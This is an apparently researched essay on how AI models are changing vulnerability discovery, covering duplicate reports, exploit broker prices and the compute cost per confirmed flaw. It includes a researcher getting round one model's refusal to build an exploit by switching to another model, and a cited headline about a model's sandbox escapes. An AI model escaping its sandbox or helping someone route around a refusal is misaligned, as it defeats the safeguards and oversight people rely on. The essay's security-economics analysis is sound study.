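In early 2026, open-source maintainers noticed that different people were reporting the same flaws more often. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted Willy Tarreau's account of reports to the Linux kernel's security mailing list. Two years earlier, the list had received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week, with AI-written junk accounting for the increase, and then in 2026 to between five and ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau added that duplicates now arrived every day, which had never happened before. Another kernel maintainer, Greg Kroah-Hartman (greg k-h, 2026), described different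 groups reporting the same issue within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. The kernel's new documentation warns that when a bug is found with AI, several researchers tend to find it at once, often on the same day. Tom's Hardware reported that the documentation also requires people to report such bugs publicly, since there is little point in keeping a bug secret when several people have already found it independently.

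The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, have seen something similar. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one a day, and were much better than before. The same curl flaw can be reported several days in a row, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

None of these maintainers gives a percentage, so there is no 2026 figure to compare with the 12.7%. More reports would also produce more duplicates even if the searchers had nothing in common. Suppose the kernel had 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and each took four days to fix. A new report would repeat one still awaiting a fix about once in five years at two or three reports a week, but every four or five days at seven or eight a day, when some 30 reports would be open at any time. Reports would have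 risen about twentyfold and duplicates about 400-fold.

Volume alone doesn't fully explain a duplicate every day. On the same assumptions, that rate would require a pool of only about 225 flaws. The kernel clearly had more, since the list had received several hundred mostly valid reports by the time Tarreau wrote. More likely, searchers keep finding flaws in the same part of a larger pool. The arithmetic is rough, and it doesn't show whether this happens because the models resemble each other or because some flaws are so shallow that any competent search would find them first.

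Telling these apart requires running different systems on the same code and comparing what each finds. There is little published evidence of this kind. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises an analysis by Greptile, which makes a code-review tool, in which GPT 5.5 was better at catching missing behaviour and wrong data, and Claude Opus 4.7 was better at catching faulty error handling. These were ordinary bugs in AI-written code rather than vulnerabilities, and Greptile built a feature on the result. This suggests that two different models overlap less than two copies of one model, but it doesn't show by how much.

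The effect on how long a flaw stays secret depends on the flaw. If outsiders disclosed everything four times as fast, the hazard in BUSBY's data would rise from 0.145 to 0.58 a year, the mean life would fall from 6.9 years to 1.7, and a holder would lose 44 percent of a stock each year. But reports can quadruple without disclosed vulnerabilities quadrupling. Stenberg (2026) describes an AI scan of curl that produced 45 findings, of which the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as plain bugs. The increase is also likely to be uneven. A kernel flaw that a popular model finds on request may now stay secret for days, while one that takes an unusual idea to find may last as long as it did in 2010. No one has measured how long flaws of the second kind stay secret since AI models became good at finding flaws.

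### When a hint is enough

People can also find the same flaw because one of them revealed a clue. In August 2026, Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported that about ten minutes after he shared a security fix for discussion, the affected website had already received probes for that kind of flaw (Willison, 2026). Review and release normally take days or weeks. Madhavapeddy then tested his own AI agents and found that they could produce the exploit from a rough idea of the flaw. One model, Claude Fable, refused, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro.

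Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, concluded from this that a rumour is enough for an AI agent. The account supports a narrower claim, because the ten-minute probes followed a public patch, which contains far more information than a rumour, and a probe is only an attempt. Their speed suggests automated monitoring of public code but does not show that an AI worked out the flaw. Only Madhavapeddy's own test involved the rumour, and it was a single case run by someone who already knew the answer and could recognise success. How often agents fail on a vague hint, or chase a false one, remains unknown.

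Experts could find a flaw from a hint before AI, but AI changes how many people can do so and how quickly. Developers told Ablon and Bogart that knowing which library contained a bug was enough for an experienced colleague to find it, so they avoided discussing their work even hypothetically. Public finds also drew other researchers to the same code. Of BUSBY's exploits, 24 relied on flaws very close in the code to ones that someone else had disclosed. By 2016, 13 of the 24 were dead, though nine had survived even with a patch right next to them. Several of the Android rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues counted involve Stagefright, a media library that became notorious in 2015.

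This matters most for embargoes, the agreed silence between a private report and a public fix. Willison passes on Madhavapeddy's view that open-source embargoes can't work when flaws are found this quickly. Delays are also growing for defenders. The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying tool, said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and over 40 in the past month, three-quarters of which contained something worth fixing. The maintainer added that the official identifiers for public advisories used to take two or three days to get, but were now taking three to four weeks.

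### Estimating what remains

Overlap between searchers can also give an estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. Ecologists count fish in a lake this way: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 percent. If it found 30 percent of everything, its 30 flaws imply a total of 100. Together the teams have found 58, so 42 remain. With lists of n₁ and n₂ flaws and m in common, the estimate is

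N̂ = n₁n₂ / m

The calculation assumes that a flaw on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In the invented program with 200 flaws, this assumption is badly wrong. Each hunter finds about 37, they share about 18, and the formula gives a total of about 77. The two have found 57 between them, so they would conclude that 20 flaws remain, when the true number is 143. The overlap comes almost entirely from the shallow flaws, so it gives almost no information about how many deep ones there are.

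The size of the error depends on how the two searchers' chances vary together across the flaws. For long lists, approximately,

N̂ ≈ N / (1 + cov(p, q) / (p̄q̄))

where N is the true number, p̄ and q̄ are the two searchers' average chances of finding a flaw, and cov(p, q) is the covariance, which is positive when both tend to find the same flaws. Positive covariance makes the estimate too low. Negative covariance, from searchers who specialise in different things, makes it too high.

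People who run similar models tend to find the same flaws, so their covariance is strongly positive. Many duplicate reports can then make a program look nearly free of flaws when only the easy ones are running out. Hints passed between searchers have the same effect. Curl shows how misleading this could be. It is more than 25 years old, security researchers have examined it heavily, and AI-assisted reports had been arriving daily for months. Yet Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the release of 14 October would fix 22 more, one of them serious enough to bring the release date forward.

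Ablon and Bogart note that BUSBY's low collision rate could mean that flaws are so plentiful that two groups rarely pick the same one, or that each flaw is very hard to find. Security experts have long disagreed about this. Bruce Schneier has argued that flaws are plentiful, while Dan Geer thought them scarce enough for the US government to buy up the supply. The low overlap between private developers and public bug hunters doesn't show who is right, because the two groups search in different places and would find few of the same flaws whether flaws were plentiful or scarce.

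Better estimates require deliberately different searchers, such as a fuzzer, a person reading the code and two unrelated models, and separate totals for shallow and deep flaws. Another approach is to plant known flaws and measure the share that a search finds, which requires no second searcher. Ablon and Bogart cite one such test in which fuzzers found less than 2 percent of the planted flaws. The result applies to real flaws only if the planted ones are equally hard to find, which the people who plant them can't easily check.

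## Using exploit prices as evidence of difficulty

There is no good record of how long people take to develop exploits for current phones and browsers, but exploit brokers publish prices for them. These prices are an imperfect substitute for working time because they also depend on how badly someone wants the exploit, who else can supply it and how long it will stay secret. An exploit worth millions may therefore not have taken years to build. Some of the best-known prices are also only offers, which nobody may ever have accepted.

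### What buyers pay for

*What Is a Bug Worth?* (Ellis, 2026) distinguishes four products. The first is the flaw, which software makers buy through bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) so they can fix it. The second is a primitive, a single working component of an exploit, such as the ability to overwrite a chosen piece of memory. Brokers buy primitives to assemble into larger exploits. The third is a full chain, which takes over a device from start to finish. Its buyers are mostly governments and surveillance companies. The fourth is access, meaning the target's messages or location, however the seller gets them. According to a US indictment from March 2025, the Chinese contractor i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account. A stolen password would have served i-Soon's customers just as well, so that price is weak evidence of how hard exploits are to build.

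Buyers may also pay for maintenance. Ellis gives the example of a $7 million exploit chain that needs $200,000 of maintenance a month. After 35 months, the maintenance would have cost as much as the chain.

Governments and their contractors buy most of their exploits on what Ablon and Bogart call the grey market, where the flaw stays secret. They usually demand exclusivity, and a typical lease lasts about two years. In 2017 most grey-market exploits sold for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for as much as $300,000. Bug-bounty platforms paid an average of $300 to $650 per flaw. These prices are for different goods, since a grey-market buyer gets a reliable, secret exploit, while a bounty often buys only a description of a flaw.

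### Which prices to believe

*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, ranks the evidence in eight tiers. Court records come first, followed by leaked invoices, government disclosures and journalism with named sources. A sale counts as confirmed only if the evidence for it falls in one of these four tiers. The lower four are journalism with anonymous sources, published offers, forum listings and industry estimates.

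In the best-documented sale, Peter Williams, an executive at a US defence contractor, stole eight exploits from his employer and sold them to the Russian broker Operation Zero. According to the court case, the broker paid $1.3 million, or about $162,500 per exploit. That price is little evidence of what the exploits cost to develop, because Williams didn't have to recover that cost.

Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian surveillance company, are a better source of prices for ordinary exploits. Between 2013 and 2015 the company bought three non-exclusive Adobe Flash exploits from one developer, for $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000. It paid $95,000 for an exclusive Windows exploit after the seller asked for $150,000. The best-known price reported by journalists is the $900,000 that the FBI paid the company Azimuth in 2016 to get into a locked iPhone. Ablon and Bogart, working from an earlier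 press figure of about $1 million, thought high demand for a way into the phone had probably raised the price.

No fixed discount converts a published offer into a likely sale price. According to the compilation, which cites Operation Zero's $20 million offer alongside the Williams sale, brokers have historically paid 30 to 70 percent of their advertised maximum. The Williams figure of $162,500 is less than 1 percent of that offer, but the two aren't directly comparable because the offer was for a complete phone chain. Published prices can also be too low. One firm told Ablon and Bogart that it charged three to five times the prices listed by Zerodium, another broker, though others told them that sellers often exaggerate to anyone who might publish the figure.

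Forum listings are even weaker evidence, because the exploit may not exist. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* includes an exploit against Joomla, a program for running websites, with an asking price of $80,000. Even the asking price can be unclear. Red Hot Cyber (2025) reports that in November 2025 a seller auctioned a supposed flaw in a WordPress plugin with about 3,800 installations, with a starting bid of $3,500 and a buy-now price of $6,000. KELA, a company that monitors criminal forums, describes what looks like the same flaw with a starting bid of $500 and a buy-now price of $1,500.

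### Current offers

Of the three best-known brokers, Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, has the most recent price list. The security company TrendAI compiled it in early 2026 for *Edge Under Siege*, which treats Zerodium's prices as historical. The United States announced sanctions against the network of the third broker, Operation Zero, on 24 February 2026 (Lis, Streatfeild and colleagues, 2026, *US Sanctions Russian Zero‑Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*). The sanctions make it harder for Operation Zero to deal with foreigners but don't show that it has stopped buying.

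Crowdfense's highest offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Zerodium had set its own record in September 2019, when it offered more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits for the first time (Paganini, 2019). Software makers now pay large rewards too. Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, according to the announcement quoted in Schneier's *Apple’s Bug Bounty Program*, and Google's new maximum is $1.5 million, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M*. "Zero-click" in the table means that the victim doesn't have to do anything.

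| Buyer | Target | Date of offer | Maximum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerodium | Android, zero-click chain | September 2019 | $2.5 million | Paganini |
| Crowdfense | Phone, zero-click chain sent by text message | 2024 | $9 million | SecurityWeek |
| Operation Zero | Telegram, full chain | March 2025 | $4 million | SecurityWeek |
| Crowdfense | iPhone, zero-click chain | Early 2026 | $7 million | TrendAI |
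| Crowdfense | Chrome on a desktop computer, full chain | Early 2026 | $1.5 million | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | WordPress, running code remotely | Early 2026 | $500,000 | TrendAI |
| Crowdfense | Cisco or Fortinet network device, running code remotely | Early 2026 | $100,000 | TrendAI |
| Apple | Zero-click chain, reported for repair | 2025 | $2 million before bonuses | Schneier |
| Google | Pixel phone, zero-click chain that persists | 2026 | $1.5 million | Help Net Security |

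The low prices in the table may be better evidence of difficulty than the high ones. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and similar devices are cheap for the access they provide, since attackers have used a single exploit against hundreds of victims. If many buyers want a type of exploit and it stays cheap, a likely reason is that many people can make it. Weak demand could also explain the low prices, because Crowdfense's customers may care more about reading one person's phone than about entering a company's network. A high price for a phone exploit chain is harder to interpret, because either strong demand or great difficulty would produce it.

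### From 22 days of work to a sale price

Ablon and Bogart estimate the labour in an average exploit at $29,915. They start from a salary of $150,000 and add 40 percent for the employer's other costs, or about $805 for each of 261 working days. They multiply that rate by their figure of 37 working days for searching and building. They conclude that most of an exploit's cost comes from its value to buyers and the lack of supply, rather than labour.

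The table below adds failed searches and other costs, using figures from their interviews and the 15 percent commission that Ellis reports for one well-known broker. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost included | Assumption | Total per exploit sold |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 22 calendar days, or 15.73 working days | $12,700 |
| Searching | Another 30 calendar days, or 21.45 working days | $29,900 |
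| Failed searches, maintenance and holidays | One researcher completes four exploits a year | $52,500 |
| Exploits that nobody buys | Half of those completed | $105,000 |
| Broker's commission | 15% of the sale price | $123,500 |

The seller in this example breaks even at a price of about $124,000, excluding the cost of test equipment. That may be too high, because the assumptions come from different groups. The team that reported four exploits a year may have counted only exploits it sold, in which case the fourth row counts unsold work twice. Without that row, the break-even price is about $62,000.

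The typical sale price was $50,000 to $100,000, so labour could account for nearly all of the price of an ordinary exploit once failures are included. Ablon and Bogart's interviews support this more than their conclusion does. Developers described thin profits, and one company lost money on exploits in 2015 but carried on because it enjoyed the work. Their conclusion is more convincing for rare, expensive exploits. If a government urgently needs to get into one phone and only one seller has a way in, the seller can charge far more than the work cost.

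The calculation doesn't work in reverse, from price to days of work. Charlie Miller, a security researcher, described in 2007 how he had sold an exploit for the Linux kernel. According to the compilation, one US agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. At $805 a day, the three prices imply 12, 99 and 62 days of work on the same exploit.

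A completed sale suggests that the seller expected to spend less than the price, unless they were working for pleasure or had stolen the exploit. An offer that nobody accepts suggests that the people able to do the work wanted more money or didn't trust the buyer. Published price lists don't show which offers were accepted, so they support neither inference.

### The $25 WordPress exploit

In July 2026 Adam Kues, a researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find and exploit a flaw in WordPress, a program that runs hundreds of millions of websites. The exploit let someone without an account take control of a site in its default configuration. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) calls it the first critical flaw of its kind in WordPress's core code in nearly a decade. In Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026),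 Kues put the cost at about $25. RCE, or remote code execution, is the ability to run one's own program on someone else's machine. The brokers' price of $500,000 is about 20,000 times the cost Kues gave.

Both numbers in the ratio are misleading. The $500,000 matches Crowdfense's published offer, but Kues reported the flaw to WordPress and no broker bought it. SecurityWeek reported that in 2021 Zerodium temporarily raised its usual offer for such an exploit from $100,000 to $300,000. The broker would also be paying for secrecy. Two other groups reproduced the whole exploit within days of WordPress releasing a patch on 17 July.

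The $25 is a share of a $200 monthly subscription, not a metered computing cost. Kues had used half of his weekly allowance and divided the fee accordingly. The model worked for just over ten hours, and Kues spent the next day working out what it had done and writing the report. At Ablon and Bogart's rate, that day costs about $805 and raises the total to $830. The ratio of price to cost is then about 600 with Crowdfense's offer, or 120 with Zerodium's usual one, although the model's ability is the same in every version of the calculation.

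Failed searches should also count, but Kues doesn't say how often similar runs on other software find nothing. If one in 20 succeeded, the computing cost would be $500 per exploit, which is still less than the cost of the researcher's day. The expert time per exploit would depend on how long someone spent choosing each target and checking each false alarm.

Even a correct ratio of price to cost would not measure uplift, because the price is not the cost of doing the work without AI. Someone who happened to find the same flaw in an afternoon could have asked for the same $500,000. Ablon and Bogart's $29,915, which is 36 times $830, is closer to a baseline, but it is for an average exploit from before 2017. WordPress had gone nearly a decade without a comparable flaw, so finding and exploiting this one without AI could have cost much more.

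Kues's judgement is more useful evidence than the ratio. He writes that no researcher could have found and completed this exploit in ten hours without AI, and doubts that one could have completed it in that time even if given the flaw at the start. This is an expert's estimate, not a timed comparison, and his company benefits from the publicity. It also describes how much AI helped an expert, since Kues chose the target, wrote instructions to stop the model from assuming unrealistic conditions, and asked it to turn the first flaw into full control of the site.

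### What cheap discovery should do to prices

If AI lets more people find the same flaws, a buyer should pay less for each one, both because sellers have more competition and because the flaw will stay secret for less time. The second effect is easy to estimate. Suppose an exploit is worth v a year while it remains secret, outsiders disclose such flaws at a rate h, and the buyer discounts future benefits at a rate r. With no time limit, the exploit is worth

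V = v / (h + r)

and over a lease of T years it is worth

V = v (1 − e^(−(h + r)T)) / (h + r)

If the disclosure rate quadrupled from the 0.145 a year in Ablon and Bogart's data and the buyer discounted at 10 percent a year, an exploit bought outright would lose 64 percent of its value, but a two-year lease would lose only 31 percent. A week of access would lose very little. Both formulas also assume that disclosure makes an exploit worthless, which understates its value to the buyer. Margin Research's *Introducing the Half-Day* (2026) notes that a manufacturer may never patch the version a target uses, so the exploit still works but carries a different risk.

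Faster disclosure and patching can also raise prices. An agency that always needs one working exploit for a given phone would have to replace it every 1.7 years instead of every 6.9. Competition would keep the price down if AI made new exploits for that phone easy to produce, but if AI mostly removed the easier flaws, the agency would have to compete for the few that remained. Easier discovery should therefore widen the price gap between exploits for ordinary software and those for the hardest targets. Ellis expects a similar split, with fewer sales in the middle of the market, but says he would be wrong if mid-priced suppliers stay in business.

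In spring 2026, Google cut standard payments for Chrome flaws and raised its top reward for phones from $1 million to $1.5 million. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that the phone programme now favours flaws that are harder for AI tools to detect. These rewards are imperfect evidence of difficulty because Google sets them itself, and the Chrome cut partly reflects the work of reading reports. According to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), Google said that AI had made it easier to write detailed reports of little value. Google still expected its total payments to exceed the record $17.1 million of 2025.

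In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek uses broker prices to argue that discovery is not becoming a commodity. The highest offers rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to between $7 million and $9 million, which he thinks would not have happened if AI had made valuable flaws plentiful. But the $9 million offer dates from 2024, before buyers could respond to the models of 2026. Phone makers also added defences throughout the period, which would raise prices even without any change in AI. Vlcek works for AISLE, which benefits if customers believe that the best discoveries remain scarce. His argument is more persuasive for the most expensive phone exploit chains than for flaws in WordPress or a firewall.

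A clearer example of extra supply affecting the market predates capable AI. In May 2020, Zerodium stopped accepting several kinds of iPhone exploit because it had received too many, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Zero-day broker Zerodium increases payouts for WordPress RCEs*. A similar announcement today would be better evidence of a glut than a cut in one advertised price, especially if it covered software in which AI had recently found many flaws.

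Price changes are easier to interpret alongside the number of sales. If prices fall while sales rise, supply has probably grown. If both fall, buyers may have left the market, perhaps because of sanctions. If prices rise while sales fall, that suggests exploits have become scarcer, and if both rise, that suggests stronger demand. To attribute a change to AI, an evaluator would need sales of similar exploits, on the same terms, from before and after a capable model became available. The confirmed sales described above all predate the models of 2026.

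## Measuring how fast AI finds unknown flaws

Since 2025, several organisations have published how much they spent on computing to search software with AI, and how many flaws they found. These figures are closer to a cost of discovery than broker prices, which show what someone offered for a flaw. But they imply anything from $3 to $20,000 per flaw, depending on which costs and which flaws one counts.

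### From a prompt to a confirmed flaw

To search for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, Carlini and colleagues put the target program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off environment with no internet connection, and asked the model to find a security vulnerability. In each run, the model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and ends with either a report or a statement that it found nothing. A search may take hundreds or thousands of runs, each starting from a different file so that they don't all find the same bug. The model first ranks the files from 1 (perhaps a list of constants) to 5 (perhaps code that reads data from the internet), and the search starts with the 5s. In another run, the model rereads each report and drops any that are correct but unimportant. Human contractors check the most serious of the remaining reports before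 Anthropic contacts the software's makers.

Other groups organise the work a little differently. Mozilla built its system on top of its existing fuzzing machines and compares each finding with bugs it already knows about, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes "scout" and "analyst" agents that look for flaws, followed by separate stages for validating the flaws, judging whether they are exploitable and writing patches.

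Timing a search for unknown flaws requires records from every step. An evaluator needs the software version, whether the model had source code, and any hints it was given about where to look. The records should also give the number of runs, including failures, what they cost, how many ran at once, and what made the search stop. They should say how many reports the search produced and what test each had to pass. Finally, they should show how many hours people spent reviewing the reports, how many they rejected, and how many of the rest described new flaws.

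### A competition with planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. The organisers planted most of the flaws, so they knew how many there were to find. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the August 2025 final, in which seven teams' systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models. The targets were real open-source programs with 63 planted flaws, most of them newly written so that no model could have seen them in training. The organisers supplied harnesses, and in two-thirds of the scored tasks they also pointed the systems to a recent change in the code. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program fail.

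Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 percent, up from 37 percent at the semifinal a year earlier, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues then ran an ordinary fuzzer without AI on the same flaws three times, for up to six hours each time, and it found 34. The AI systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed in all three runs, 15 of them in tasks that pointed to a recent code change.

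This comparison measures what AI adds to a fuzzer, but not what it adds to a person's work. The fuzzer's task was also easier, because Zhang and colleagues ran it only on harnesses that could reach a flaw, while the competing systems had to cover as many as 50 harnesses per task. Two of the top three systems stopped working partway through the final, so the results partly reflect engineering failures.

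The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. In the week of the result, DARPA counted 18. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 using the competition's database. By March 2026, the finalists had found 83 more in a follow-up programme covering over 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this is the cost per success, where a success could be a failing input, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle of these. Several teams could also succeed on the same flaw. Spending in the final totaled $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 72 distinct flaws (54 planted and 18 real). That is more than 30 times DARPA's figure, although it somewhat overstates the cost of discovery because the money also paid for patches.

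### Searches of real software

Google DeepMind and Project Zero built an AI agent called Big Sleep, which had found its first unknown flaw in real software by November 2024, according to Google's *A summer of security*. In August 2025 Google announced that it had reported Big Sleep's first 20 flaws, mostly in open-source programs such as the video library FFmpeg (Deccan Chronicle, *Google’s AI Agent ‘Big Sleep’ Flags 20 Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*). The agent finds and reproduces each flaw by itself, and a person then verifies it (Çelebi, 2025, *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*). Calculating a speed from this count would also require the number of runs and the hours spent checking. In July 2025 Google also used Big Sleep to identify a flaw in the database SQLite that only attackers knew about, which Google Cloud credits to both the agent and intelligence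 about the attackers.

Mozilla shipped between 20 and 30 security fixes a month for Firefox in 2025, and 423 in April 2026. Of those 423, 271 were fixes in Firefox 150 for flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Outside researchers reported another 41 flaws. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with methods such as fuzzing.

An earlier scan with Claude Opus 4.6 led to only 22 fixes in Firefox 148, according to the Mozilla statement quoted in Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) cites the two numbers as evidence of how much better the newer model performs. But Mozilla built its own search system between the two scans, and it credits both better methods and better models for the improvement. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort,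 and Mozilla doesn't report their hours or the computing cost.

In a cleaner comparison of models, Carlini and colleagues ran each one once on about 7,000 entry points into roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the crashes by severity on a five-step scale. The older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced about 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps, and Mythos Preview produced 595. That is a little over twice as many, compared with 12 times as many Firefox flaws. The gap was wider for serious crashes. The older models each produced one crash on the third step and none above it, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs.

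These figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is better at finding vulnerabilities than the previous version (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). It also costs less to use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### The hindsight error

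In the OpenBSD search, the successful run accounted for under $50 of the nearly $20,000 spent on all 1,000 runs. Giving $50 as the cost of the flaw is like giving the price of one ticket as the cost of winning a lottery. If a run costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, the expected cost of a success is

c / p

The average run cost about $20. One success in 1,000 runs suggests that each run has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding, for an expected cost of $20,000 per success, which is 400 times the figure for the successful run. But a single success is very weak evidence about that chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval goes from about one in 40,000 to one in 180, so the expected cost could be between $3,600 and $800,000.

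This calculation assumes that every run had the same chance of finding the flaw, but each one focused on a different file, and probably only a few had much chance. Someone who knew the right file could have skipped most of the others. This is why tests like Fort's, which give a model the faulty function, provide little evidence about the cost of a search.

The $20,000 is a fair price for someone who needed that particular flaw, but the average of a few hundred dollars per finding is more apt for someone who would accept any flaw in OpenBSD. The flaw became the example because it was the most serious one the search produced, so a second search at the same price might not produce one as serious.

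Choosing which projects to write about can introduce the same error. Carlini and colleagues also describe a search of FFmpeg that cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, one of them 16 years old. Anthropic has since scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and a fair average would include the cost of any scans that found nothing. Accounts by individuals can have the same problem. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience found a flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours using two free models. This shows that a novice can succeed but not how often, and a reporter who had found nothing would have been less likely to write about it.

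### The cost of a confirmed flaw

A figure that avoids the hindsight error has to include the failed runs and the time people spend on review:

cost per confirmed flaw = (total compute + review labour) / confirmed new flaws

If people spend h hours reviewing each report and are paid w an hour, reviewing R reports costs R × h × w. False reports, duplicates and reports of flaws the makers already knew about raise this cost because people spend time on them without confirming any new flaws.

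Suppose the OpenBSD search produced 48 reports and each took a day to review, at Ablon and Bogart's rate of $805 a day. The review would cost $38,640, nearly twice as much as the computing. If half the reports described real, new flaws, computing and review together would cost about $2,440 per confirmed flaw.

In November 2026 OpenAI reported that a single run of its cyber model had validated and written patches for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which would let someone with limited access to a machine take control of it. The run's computing cost was $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*). The system had identified 1,724 flaws in all and exploited 948 of them in testing (Slashdot, 2026, *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws*). But people were already discussing a third of the flaws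 in public (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). If that share applies to the 948, about 632 were new.

A much smaller test by the security company Echo cost much less. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had three models search the same three open-source packages. The search cost $303 with Claude Mythos 5.1, $30 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 with GLM-5.3. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo cut to 121 distinct potential issues. All three models had found only one of these. Automated tests then confirmed 31 of the 121 as high-severity flaws.

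The table gives only the computing cost, not the cost of review labour. For OpenBSD, it uses an assumed count of 48 findings, because Carlini and colleagues say only "several dozen".

| Search | Total compute | What counts as a flaw | Number | Compute per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge final | $359,000 | Planted and real flaws | 72 | $5,000 |
| AI Cyber Challenge final | $359,000 | Real flaws only, by DARPA's count | 18 | $19,900 |
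| OpenBSD | $20,000 | The most serious flaw | 1 | $20,000 |
| OpenBSD | $20,000 | All findings | About 48 | $420 |
| Linux kernel | $1.2 million | Identified | 1,724 | $700 |
| Linux kernel | $1.2 million | Exploited in testing | 948 | $1,270 |
| Linux kernel | $1.2 million | Exploited and not already public | About 632 | $1,900 |
| Echo's three packages | $355 | Distinct potential issues | 121 | $3 |
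| Echo's three packages | $355 | Confirmed as high severity | 31 | $11 |

The table can't be used to rank the searches, because the targets and standards of proof differ too much. Echo's $11 per confirmed high-severity flaw is also unrealistically low. If a person spent just one hour on each of its 121 issues, that cost would rise to about $400, nearly all of it labour.

### False reports and inflated severity

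The share of false reports depends heavily on whether a machine can check them. For memory errors, a tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when it touches memory it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, and every one was real. A login page that lets in the wrong person doesn't crash, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge they can't verify such logic flaws nearly as well.

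An AI agent's report of a flaw can be false even when the agent has tried out an attack. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes searches with AI agents at Arizona State University. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, each with an attack that they had tried on a local copy. A second round of automated checks left half of the reports for people to read, and many of those were still false. Some attacks worked only in the test environment. In another case, an agent reported that one user could see another's data when both were supposed to have access to it.

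The largest set of human checks comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. By May 2026 the model had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, examined 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were both real and as serious as the model had rated them.

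Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts that so many are real. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger in September. It listed 2,736 findings. Software makers had fixed 202 of them, and another 247 were withdrawn or duplicates. Those 247 are 9 percent of the ledger, about what Anthropic's figure implies, but 55 percent of the findings with a final outcome. The 9 percent is probably too low, because most findings were still waiting for an outcome, and the 55 percent is probably too high, because withdrawing a report is quicker than fixing a flaw. Anthropic's dashboard gave a higher number of fixes, 421.

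The evidence that models overrate severity is stronger. Among findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. In Echo's test, that share fell from 45 to 26 percent after validation. Carlini and colleagues had reported much better agreement in April, when contractors gave exactly the same rating as the model in 89 percent of 198 reports. Maintainers may be stricter because they know which parts of their program an attacker can reach. Of five vulnerabilities reported in curl, one was confirmed, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms.

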